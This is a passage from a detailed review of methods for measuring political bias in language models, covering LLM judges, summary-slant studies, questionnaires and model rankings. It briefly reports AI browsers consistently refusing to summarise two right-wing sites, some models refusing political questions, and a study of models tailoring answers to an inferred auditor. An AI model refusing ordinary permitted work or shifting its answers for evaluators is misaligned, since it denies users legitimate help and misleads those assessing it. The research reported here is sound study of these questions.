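- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other without being asked to
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The grader combined these into a score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's reference answers scored above zero. Most of the bias appeared on charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. The page still covers only those models and doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people.

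OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, for example, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay in favour of more work visas and one for an essay against. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair, judging whether one response was better or the two were similarly helpful. A pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%.

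By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. The score doesn't show which side got the better response in the remaining pairs. A model could write strongly slanted essays by default and still score 100% if it argued equally well for either side on request.

Anthropic also measured how often models refused, which ranged from almost never for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4, and how often their responses acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46% of responses, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%, a figure Anthropic corrected from 28%. Acknowledging opposing views counts as a mild fault in IssueBench when a user has asked for one side only, so the same essay could get opposite ratings on the two tests. In June 2026, an archived copy of Anthropic's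 *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which contains the test's code and instructions, still described the 2025 version.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, an outside test from May 2026, reports quite different results. It also used contrasting pairs of prompts, but scored consistency in sentiment and in helpfulness separately. Four models appear in both studies.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
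|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 26.8% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 42.6% | 86.8% |

GPT-5 came last of the four models on Anthropic's test and first on the other two. One possible reason is that Anthropic ran Claude and Grok with their usual system prompts (standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot) but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. Anthropic warns that these prompts can noticeably affect the results. The studies also used different requests and scoring rules.

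Newer models did not clearly do better on the outside test. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher average than Opus 4.1, but GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 scored below the earlier versions in the table.

### Do LLM judges agree with people?

Röttger and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than most. Two of them labelled 500 responses by hand and disagreed on only 14. The team then tested 13 language models as judges, each with eight versions of the instructions. The best combination had an F1 score of 0.77 against the human labels, or 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same label. The judge was therefore better at identifying which side an essay took than how one-sided it was.

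The same judge scored 0.62 with the worst instructions, and two of the other models never scored above 0.46. A researcher therefore has to check a judge with the exact instructions the study will use. The 0.77 is probably slightly too high, because it is the highest score among 104 combinations tested on the same 500 responses.

The winning instructions contain a copying error. They list a negative text that briefly mentions a positive point as a core example of a "2", when it should get a 4. This seems to have done little harm, since the judge almost never confused the two sides.

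### Changing the judge

If a result reflects one judge's quirks, a different judge should give a different result. Anthropic regraded some of the responses with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness on 92% of pairs. But two graders that each call 90% of pairs even-handed will agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

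With observed agreement of 0.92 and chance agreement of 0.82, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Anthropic reports 0.55, which it calls moderate. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. The models were therefore more consistent than the human graders, but not necessarily more accurate.

The two graders' overall even-handedness scores for the models correlated at 0.86. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.16 to 0.98, so the result is weak evidence that a new grader would preserve the ranking.

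Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude gave such pairs lower scores. This looks like a disagreement about the rubric more than about politics. Because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made Llama 4, the result is also mildly reassuring about self-preference, the risk that a judge favours its own company's models.

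Some studies avoid self-preference by using a judge from a company whose models they don't test. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures whether models treat countries in international conflicts consistently, used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and tested no Anthropic models. A second judge from another company, GLM-4.7, gave rankings consistent with Claude's and led to the same main conclusions. Hiding the countries' names from the judge had only a minor effect. Elbouanani and colleagues found much more sensitivity to names, but their models labelled single sentences, while the *Poli-Bias* judge compared two full responses and had to support its scores with quotations.

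### Biases that judges share

Changing the judge can't reveal an error that all the judges make. This is a concern because *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) found that language models showed political bias even when only classifying articles.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested directly for a shared error among judges. It put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work. Three judges, chosen for their different leans (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), scored the responses on ten liberal or conservative traits. The overall scale runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the reverse of the usual direction.

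The judges agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, but they scored a balanced response too far left. On three test responses whose slant was known, their scores averaged +50.1 for the left-leaning one, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and +15.5 for the balanced one. Scores for the balanced response had a standard deviation of only 1.59, so the error was consistent across judges.

Seven of the eight models averaged between +25 and +39, and Grok averaged −8. If the real neutral point is +15.5, Claude's score falls from +25 to about +9 and Grok's falls to about −23. A single balanced text is not enough to set a new zero, but it gives reason to doubt the published one.

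The scoring system may be more to blame than the judges' politics. One of its ten traits, "nuanced pragmatism", appears to count as liberal, so a balanced response could score further left just for being balanced.

As with phrase counts, a constant bias in the scores doesn't affect comparisons between models or prompts, but it undermines any claim that a model is left or right of neutral. Researchers who only compare scores often use this to defend their method, and *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which uses a panel of three judges, relies on the same argument. The argument fails if the bias varies, for example if a judge exaggerates right-wing positions more than left-wing ones.

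Asking people to judge responses is a more direct way to check the zero point. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measured how much people on each side approved of models' responses to contentious political questions. The default responses from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal. Grok's default responses got much less approval than other responses showed was possible. Responses written to be balanced lost less than 10% of the approval that one-sided responses got from their own side. Andrew Hall's research, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, also found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning.

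These human ratings suggest that the left lean is not an artifact of using LLM judges. But defining neutrality as approval from both sides can give different results from defining it as the midpoint between two parties or as equal treatment of two requests. An answer that both sides like may also be vague or omit a fact that neither wants to hear.

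## How is slant measured in summaries?

A model summarising a news article has to take its facts and arguments from the article, whereas a model writing an essay on immigration chooses its own. When the article is used as the neutral reference, a score of zero means only that the summary is as slanted as the article.

Here is a short invented article:

> The Senate voted 52 to 48 on Tuesday to repeal the estate tax. Supporters said the tax forces some families to sell their farms. Opponents said only the richest households would benefit. The Treasury expects to lose $30 billion a year.

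A model might summarise it in either of these ways:

> **A.** The Senate voted to repeal the death tax, which forces some families to sell their farms.

> **B.** The Senate voted to repeal the estate tax. Opponents said only the richest households would benefit, and the Treasury expects to lose $30 billion a year.

| Change | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | The opponents' argument and the cost | The supporters' argument |
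| Stressed | Family farms | Rich households and lost revenue |
| Words replaced | "Estate tax" became "death tax" | None |
| Claims altered | The supporters' claim became a fact | None |

Summary A is slanted to the right of the article, and summary B is slanted to the left. B's slant is harder to catch because everything in B is accurate, so it would pass a fact-check, and a count of partisan phrases would show no change. Only someone who knows that the article also quoted the supporters would notice the slant.

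### Measuring the shift

The simplest measure is

shift = slant of summary − slant of article

Suppose a model summarizes a left-wing article with a slant score of −0.6, and the summary scores −0.4. The summary still leans left, but the shift is +0.2, which is to the right. If the same model turns a right-wing article at +0.6 into a summary at +0.4, the shift is −0.2. The model tones down both sides equally, but its average shift depends on the mix of articles. If three quarters of the articles are left-wing and the rest are right-wing, the average is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = +0.1, and the model appears to push the news to the right.

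A researcher can avoid this by fitting a line:

summary = a + b × article

Here b is the share of an article's slant that the summary keeps, and a is the shift left or right that is the same for every summary. The model in the example has b = 2/3 and a = 0. A model with the same b and a = −0.1 would produce summaries at −0.5 and +0.3, toning down both articles and also shifting them left.

Other studies each test for one kind of change. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tests whether summaries of debates represent speakers equally accurately regardless of their party, language or place in the speaking order. Zhou and Tan, in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023), swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in the same articles and found that the summaries gave Trump less emphasis. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated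 Content* (2025) checked whether summaries kept the positive, neutral or negative framing of their source. In news interviews, 7.3% to 8.6% of summaries turned neutral framing negative, and at least 8.9% turned negative framing neutral. Because these changes go in opposite directions, most of them would cancel out in an average.

### Collapse to the centre

In *Left, Right, or Center?* (January 2026), Molly Kennedy and colleagues tested whether models summarise news in line with how they label it. Nine models labelled 12,000 articles as left, centre or right, and the researchers compared these labels with those from AllSides. Each model then summarised 1,000 other articles under four instructions: faithful, centrist, left and right. Both sets contained equal numbers of left, centre and right articles. One LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, labelled all the summaries.

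The models labelled articles poorly. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 48% of the AllSides labels, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. All the closed models labelled too many articles as centrist, an error the paper calls "center-collapse".

The table shows how often the judge's label for a summary matched the instruction, for five of the models. For faithful summaries, it shows how often the judge's label matched the article's AllSides label.

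| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.8% | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

All nine models were worse at writing right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones, and each of the four open-weight models succeeded at right-leaning ones at most 17% of the time. When a model failed, the judge usually rated the summary centrist and rarely rated it as leaning the opposite way. A model's difficulty writing right-leaning text on request is therefore not evidence that its ordinary summaries lean left.

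The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is a weak point. It was also one of the nine models, and its labels for the 12,000 articles had a kappa of only 0.205 with the AllSides labels, which is about 47% agreement with three equally common labels. If a model copied every article word for word, the judge would still give the copies the expected label only about 47% of the time, so Grok's 44.2% for faithful summaries is close to the best score the test allows. The low scores in that column are therefore weak evidence of whether models remove slant. Comparing the judge's label for each summary with the judge's label for the original article would have been more informative.

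Gemini's tendency to call articles centrist may also explain part of the collapse in the summaries. Its labels for Grok's summaries show that it can recognise right-leaning text, but it may need stronger cues for the right than for the left. The study can't rule this out because it has no second judge or human ratings of the summaries.

### Summaries in web browsers

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used GPT-5.2 to score both news articles and their summaries from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). In February and March 2026, they had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, using each browser's built-in summary feature.

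On average across the browsers, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning articles got a less slanted summary, and 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral one. The totals vary more by browser. The table's average scores come from the paper's counts.

| Text | Left | Neutral | Right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% | −0.019 |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% | −0.063 |
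| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% | −0.007 |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% | −0.004 |

Comet toned down about a fifth of the slanted articles, but it also added slant to some neutral ones. There were many more neutral articles to begin with, so the neutral share rose by only two percentage points.

The totals are also less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If GPT-5.2 wrongly scores a neutral article as left-leaning but scores its summary correctly, the browser seems to have removed slant that never existed. In a check on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2 matched a human annotator 80% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring points such as −1 and 0. Most of the measured reductions were also one point, because very few articles scored −2 or +2. Such mistakes partly cancel out in the totals because they affect both articles and summaries.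 The totals show a clear reduction in slant for Edge, a moderate one for Chrome and a small one for Comet.

Edge was the only browser to treat the two sides very differently. It toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. It introduced its summary as "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Even so, its average score moved left by only about 0.04 points.

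All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41.2% of articles compared with 22.6%). But critical articles outnumbered favourable ones by 4,203 to 835, so the average stance towards Republicans still rose. On a scale from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable), it went from −0.24 in the articles to between −0.20 and −0.21 in the summaries. The average stance towards Democrats rose by a similar amount, from −0.10 to between −0.06 and −0.07.

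The results also varied by topic. Of the neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% got a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. For immigration, the figures were 10% and 2%. But on Israel and the Middle East, the browsers toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones.

Xia and colleagues had also planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two right-wing sites, but dropped them because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their pages. A score based on summaries can't detect this kind of unequal treatment.

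### Several articles at once

A summary of several articles has to divide its space among them, so a model can favour one side without rewording anything. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open-weight models summarise groups of articles about the same event, with equal numbers from left, centre and right outlets. A classifier trained on labelled news then estimated what share of each summary leaned left, centre or right. The researchers expected an unbiased model to give each leaning a third of the summary. The table shows six of the models.

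| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.3% | 4.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |

Only the smallest Qwen model is clearly left-leaning, although the paper describes the small Qwen models in general that way. Ten of the 13 models, including all four Llama models, produced more right-leaning than left-leaning text.

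The classifier labelled only 4% to 22% of the text centrist, whereas Kennedy and colleagues found that summaries converged on the centre. The models and tasks differed, but the scorers probably explain much of the gap in results. Gemini 3 Pro overuses the centre label, and this classifier may underuse it. Huang and colleagues compared the summaries with an ideal of one third each for left, centre and right, not with the classifier's scores for the input articles. If the classifier would label 50% of those articles right-leaning, Llama-3 8B's 54% would be a shift of only four percentage points. As with a biased LLM judge, the differences between models are more reliable than the measured lean of any one model.

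They also counted how many of the people, places and organisations in the articles appeared in the summaries. The models kept only about 7% to 10% of them, so every summary is highly selective. Prompts that asked for fairness lowered that share further.

### Comparison with partisan versions

A researcher can check whether a summary is closer to a left-wing or a right-wing account of the same event, rather than comparing it with its source. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) did this for 1,018 events in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*. They had four models summarise a centre outlet's article on each event, then used embeddings to compare each summary with one article from a left outlet and one from a right outlet.

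Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries were slightly to the right of the other models', and the gap was largest with GPT-4o mini. That gap had an effect size of 0.14, which means that Gemini's summary was further right than GPT-4o mini's for roughly 55% of events, if the differences follow a bell curve.

The near-zero result is weak evidence of neutrality. Even a slanted summary might be almost equally similar to both articles about an event, because embeddings capture topic better than position. The prompt also asked for a "neutral and objective tone", so the test shows what models do when a user requests neutrality.

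An older study, *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), used 20,344 articles on five issues, including abortion and gun control. Four models wrote a default, a pro-Democratic and a pro-Republican summary of each article. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. If a classifier recognises the pro-Democratic summaries 55% of the time and the pro-Republican ones 60%, the default is closer to the Democratic version, and the score is 55 − 60 = −5 points.

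The average score was −2.83 points, so the default summaries were slightly closer to the Democratic versions. Vicuna-7B was almost exactly balanced, at −0.04. But Vijay and colleagues did not subtract the slant of the articles. If the articles leaned towards the Democrats, a faithful summary would too. A model that exaggerates more when it imitates Republicans would also get a negative score.

### What this means for the left lean in questionnaires

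A left-leaning questionnaire score is poor evidence that a model will slant a news summary. Questionnaires place nearly all models left of centre, but only Edge's summaries were noticeably to the left of the news they summarised, and the shift was slight. Summaries from Chrome and Comet hardly differed from the original news on average.

The questionnaire results can still be right. A model can agree that the government should tax large inheritances and still report a Senate vote accurately, as a journalist with the same opinion could. The lean may matter more when the model has more freedom. In *Fair or Framed?* (2025), seven models wrote news articles from collections of opinions instead of condensing a finished article. Their articles leaned left even when the opinions were balanced, and in 33% to 38% of quotations the models changed a supporter's statement to express the opposite view.

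The summary studies can't settle how far the questionnaire lean carries over, because they differ from the questionnaire studies and from one another in several ways:

- **Task.** Some prompts asked for a neutral summary and others did not. Condensing one article also leaves less room for selection than combining several.
- **Judge.** Each study used a different scorer, and the scorers disagree even about how common centrist text is.
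- **Model age.** Vijay and colleagues tested models from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5. The browsers ran whatever models their companies had installed in early 2026, probably with hidden instructions, so a questionnaire score for Gemini may not apply to Chrome's summaries.

Zhang and colleagues had the same four models write summaries and answer World Values Survey questions. All four took a more progressive position on abortion than the average respondent worldwide, although their summaries were close to balanced. But the researchers chose the survey sections because men and women answer them differently, so the answers don't give an estimate of left-right lean to compare with the summaries.

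## Do the measures agree about the same models?

Questionnaires and text-based measures usually put a model on the same side of centre. There is much less evidence that they agree about which models lean furthest or on which topics. Few studies apply both kinds of measure to the same models, and most of those report averages for each measure without calculating how closely the two agree.

### Direction

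Rozado made the broadest comparison, scoring the same 28 models in three ways besides counting partisan phrases. An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It also labelled the sentiment of each comment about a public figure, and Rozado compared the averages for left-wing and right-wing figures. Rozado also gave every model the Political Compass and two similar web quizzes, ten times each.

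| Measure | 20 conversational models | 6 base models |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan phrases | All closer to Democrats | Closer to Democrats, but much less so |
| Policy labels | Mostly left-leaning | Mostly left-leaning, but generally less so |
| Sentiment towards public figures | Warmer towards the left | Slightly warmer towards the left |
| Three quizzes | Left of centre on average | Close to the centre |

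LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, the two models deliberately trained to lean left and right, scored on the intended side on all four measures. This suggests that each measure can detect a strong lean in either direction.

The four results aren't independent, though. The phrase counts, policy labels and sentiment scores all come from the same texts, and GPT-4o mini produced both the labels and the sentiment scores. If it rates text as more left-wing than it is, or fails to detect hostility towards conservatives, both measures could shift in the same direction. The two kinds of measure agree only if the quizzes match the text scores, which they do for conversational models.

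The measures disagree about base models, but this may only show that base models can't answer survey questions coherently. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculated that random answers to the Political Compass average out to zero, with a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis, or a standard deviation of about 2 points for one run and about 0.6 for the average of ten. A base model that picked options at random would therefore nearly always look like a centrist. Rozado tried to prevent random answers by first showing the base models some neutral questions with answers, but still suspects that incoherent answers caused the discrepancy. Lerner and Yvon cite a 2026 study by Labat and colleagues that found the survey method unusable on base models.

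In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) tested only GPT-4 but used the same topics for both kinds of measure. They had GPT-4 answer Pew's political typology quiz 200 times as an "average American" and compared its average answers with real people's answers in a 2021 Pew survey. They counted respondents who felt warmly towards Joe Biden and coldly towards Donald Trump as left-wing, and those who felt the reverse as right-wing.

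Motoki and colleagues put the answers to 19 questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a line predicting GPT-4's answers as an average American from those of left-wing respondents. The slope was 0.752, compared with 0.447 when they predicted the answers of real average Americans. If left-wing respondents scored 0.10 higher on one question than on another, GPT-4 would typically score about 0.075 higher and real average Americans about 0.045 higher. The slopes for right-wing respondents were close to zero in both cases (0.056 and 0.051). The researchers conclude that GPT-4's average American is further left than the real one.

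The slopes are weaker evidence for this than they look. A slope depends on how widely the answers are spread as well as on how closely they follow the left-wing pattern:

slope = correlation × (spread of GPT-4's answers / spread of left-wing answers)

The paper's R² values imply a correlation with left-wing respondents' answers of 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.80 for real average Americans. GPT-4's answers therefore tracked left-wing answers slightly less closely than the public's did. Its slope was steeper because its answers were about 1.8 times as spread out as the public's. A model that exaggerated the average American's answers would produce much the same result. A better test would compare GPT-4's distance from left-wing answers with its distance from right-wing answers.

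For the text measure, GPT-4 reduced each quiz question to a short theme, such as government size or US military supremacy. For each theme, it then wrote 20 one-paragraph essays from each of three perspectives: "general", left-wing and right-wing. Motoki and colleagues compared every general essay with every partisan essay on the same theme, making 400 comparisons per side for each theme.

They scored the comparisons with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. "Congress should repeal the estate tax" entails "Congress should change the tax code" and contradicts "Congress should keep the estate tax". An entailment score should therefore distinguish opposing positions better than embeddings, which often capture little more than the topic. But the model was trained mostly on short passages, and an essay makes many claims. Some may follow from the other essay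 while others contradict it, so it isn't clear what a single score for the pair means.

The general essays were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 themes and to the right-wing essays on 4, with 2 ties. If each of the 17 untied themes were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. On at least two of those 17 themes, the average scores differed by no more than 0.01.

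The main weakness of the essay comparison is that GPT-4 also wrote the partisan essays. If its right-wing essays are caricatures and its left-wing essays are reasonable, a balanced general essay will look left-wing. Essays by real left-wing and right-wing Americans would avoid this problem. The quiz and the essays show a slant in the same direction, but both depend on how well GPT-4 imitates people.

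Macmillan-Scott and colleagues avoided this problem by asking seven open-weight models matched questions in both formats and scoring the text on a fixed scale. The two formats put a model on the same side of an issue in 70.6% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each format put three quarters of the answers on the liberal side, unrelated answers would still match 62.5% of the time. But a perfect match was not possible, because the text scores contain errors. The LLM judges' median rating fell on the same side as the human consensus for only 80.5% of 200 sampled texts.

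A third measure uses human readers instead of a phrase list or an LLM judge. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked Americans to compare the answers without knowing which models had written them. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, and both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven.

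This is hard to explain as partisan suspicion, since Democrats had little reason to imagine a slant towards their own side. But Hall acknowledges that readers may perceive a correct answer as slanted. The readers' ratings support the claim that the models' text looks left-leaning to Americans, which most text-based measures also show.

### Ranking

Someone choosing between chatbots needs the measures to agree on more than the direction of slant. Rozado's study could have tested this, because it has four scores for each of 20 conversational models, but the report combines the measures without giving a correlation between any two of them.

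Rozado first converted every score to a z-score:

z = (model's score − average score) / standard deviation

The z-scores put the four measures on the same scale. He then averaged each model's four z-scores and ranked the models by the result. Google's Gemma 1.1 2B was the least biased conversational model, followed by an early version of Grok. The two most biased were Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

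Averaging the four measures makes sense if they measure the same trait with different errors, because the errors partly cancel out. If they measure different traits, the average is hard to interpret. The z-scores in this table are invented, and a negative score means that a model is further left than the average model.

| Model | Phrases | Policy labels | Sentiment | Quizzes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
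| A | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two models get the same combined rank, although A's vocabulary is unusually left-wing and its quiz answers are unusually right-wing. A user who asked A for help with an essay would have quite a different experience from one who asked it for a straight answer. Combining the measures into one ranking assumes that they agree, so the ranking can't be used as evidence that they do.

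The spread of the combined scores would give a clue. If r is the average correlation between pairs of measures, the variance of an average of four z-scores is

(1 + 3r) / 4

The standard deviation would be 1 if the measures agreed perfectly, 0.79 if r were 0.5, and 0.5 if they were unrelated. Readers can't calculate it from Rozado's table, which lists only ranks. But he published the models' responses and the judge's annotations, so readers should be able to work out the correlations from those.

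Anyone correlating the measures across models should leave out the base models and the two deliberately skewed ones. Suppose two measures are unrelated among the 20 conversational models and among the 6 base models, but both place the average base model two standard deviations to the right of the average conversational model. Pooling the 26 models would give a correlation of about 0.42. This would show that both measures separate base models from conversational ones, but not that they can rank the conversational models.

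The three text scores make up three quarters of the combined ranking, so a model's quiz results could be very different without changing its rank much. Rozado says that a different mix of methods might have produced a different ranking. A z-score of zero means that a model is average for the study, not that it is politically neutral.

The readers' ratings produced a different order. In this table, 1 is the least biased of Rozado's 20 conversational models and 20 is the most biased. The readers' order comes from Harrison, who reports average ratings for each company's models.

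| Company | Rozado's combined ranking | Slant perceived by readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 10, GPT-4 Turbo 15, GPT-4o 17 | Most left-leaning |
| xAI | Grok Beta 2 | Second most left-leaning |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6, Claude 3 Opus 8, Claude 3 Haiku 13 | In between |
| Google | Gemma 1.1 2B 1, Gemma 1.1 7B 16, Gemini 1.5 Pro 19, Gemini 1.5 Flash 20 | Least slanted |

The two sources roughly agree about OpenAI but put xAI and Google's Gemini models at opposite ends. Both could be right, because Rozado tested models from 2024 or earlier, while the readers rated some newer ones, including Gemini 2.5, and Google may have changed its models in the meantime. Google also had both the least and the most biased model in Rozado's ranking, so a company's average can be a poor guide to any one of its models.

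*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, a questionnaire study with newer models, also conflicts with the readers' ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 tied for furthest left on its Political Compass items, but Google and DeepSeek were the two companies whose models readers rated as statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average. The readers may have seen other versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, and the two studies covered different topics. Even so, a model's position on the Political Compass looks like a poor guide to how slanted its answers will seem to the public.

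A questionnaire can't be expected to match essays better than it matches another questionnaire, so it would help to know how well two measures of the same kind agree. The evidence for questionnaires is inconsistent. The January 2026 version of the paper by Sakhawat and colleagues gives a correlation of 0.55 between the economic scores of the Political Compass and SapplyValues, far below the 0.91 or more mentioned earlier. The only large-scale comparison of text measures, by Wang and colleagues, scored Reddit comments that were too short for a phrase count to work well.

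Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured how far loaded wording pushes each of ten models towards the side the wording favours, in multiple choice and in free text. The models can be ranked by the size of this effect in each format, and the two rankings compared.

When the wording differed only in contested terms, the models ranked similarly in multiple choice and free text, with a rank correlation of 0.77. DeepSeek V4 Flash moved the most in both formats and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the least. When the prompts contained a loaded claim, the rank correlation was −0.63, just short of statistical significance with ten models. Qwen 3.6 27B moved the most in multiple choice but came ninth in free text, while Mistral Large came seventh in multiple choice and first in free text.

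The tasks differed more for loaded claims than for contested terms. In multiple choice, a model had to say whether it agreed that immigration takes jobs from American workers. In free text, it had to explain how immigration does so, which assumes the claim is true. A model could reject the claim in the first format and still explain it in the second. These rankings show how easily a user can influence a model, not where the model leans by default, but they suggest that the two formats are more likely to rank models similarly when their tasks are similar.

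### Votes and conversations

A model's questionnaire results can also fail to predict its behavior even in another multiple-choice task. In Barmettler's Swiss study, eight leading models leaned left on the questionnaire but mostly sided with centrist parties in 48 real referendums. Both tasks were forced choices, so the study doesn't test whether questionnaire results match text-based measures.

For each model, Barmettler calculated the rank correlation between a party's left-right position and the model's agreement with that party. A value of −1 means agreement falls steadily from the leftmost party to the rightmost. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, and all eight models shifted in the same direction. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, but agreement with the FDP, a centre-right party, fell by only 6. Barmettler warns against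 reading too much into the size of these drops, because the questionnaire had four answer options and the referendums had two.

Memorized referendum outcomes may explain part of this result. GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, and its training data may have included news of the outcomes. If centrist parties back the winning side more often than other parties do, a model that repeated memorized outcomes would look centrist. Barmettler found no significant difference between referendums held before and after a model's release, but some of these comparisons included only eight referendums held after the release.

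The study provides weaker evidence on ranking. The correlation between the models' questionnaire positions and their referendum votes was −0.25 (p = 0.55), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so a fairly strong positive relationship is still possible. The 66 models that took the questionnaire also differed less from one another on its main left-right dimension than the members of most Swiss parties did. With so little variation, it would be hard to predict which model votes further left, even from a good questionnaire.

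The models' centrist votes on Swiss laws don't conflict with American readers' ratings of models as left-leaning, because a model could write left-leaning answers and still vote with the centre. Barmettler suggests, based on the votes, that users who see models as left-leaning may be wrong, but the American readers rated written answers about American issues and didn't see how the models would vote.

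Sakhawat and colleagues had the 26 models that took the three quizzes also label the political leaning of about 1,000 news articles. Nearly all the models scored left of centre on the quizzes, and they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. Models judging articles from their own position would be expected to label neutral articles as right-leaning instead. Labelling articles is a different task from writing, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's behaviour on a new task from its quiz scores.

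*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* tested whether questionnaire positions carry over into conversation. The researchers estimated the models' positions from forced-choice questions, then had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position, but this shift came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. When the models conversed normally, there was no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

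This could mean that the models write fairly balanced text despite leaning to one side on a questionnaire, or that their text is slanted but doesn't change minds in a single conversation. Scoring the transcripts for stance would help distinguish the two, and would directly compare a questionnaire with a text-based measure.

### Topics

An average can hide large differences between topics, on questionnaires as well as in text. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. Most models looked moderate overall, but only because their strongly partisan positions on different issues cancelled out. A model might be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

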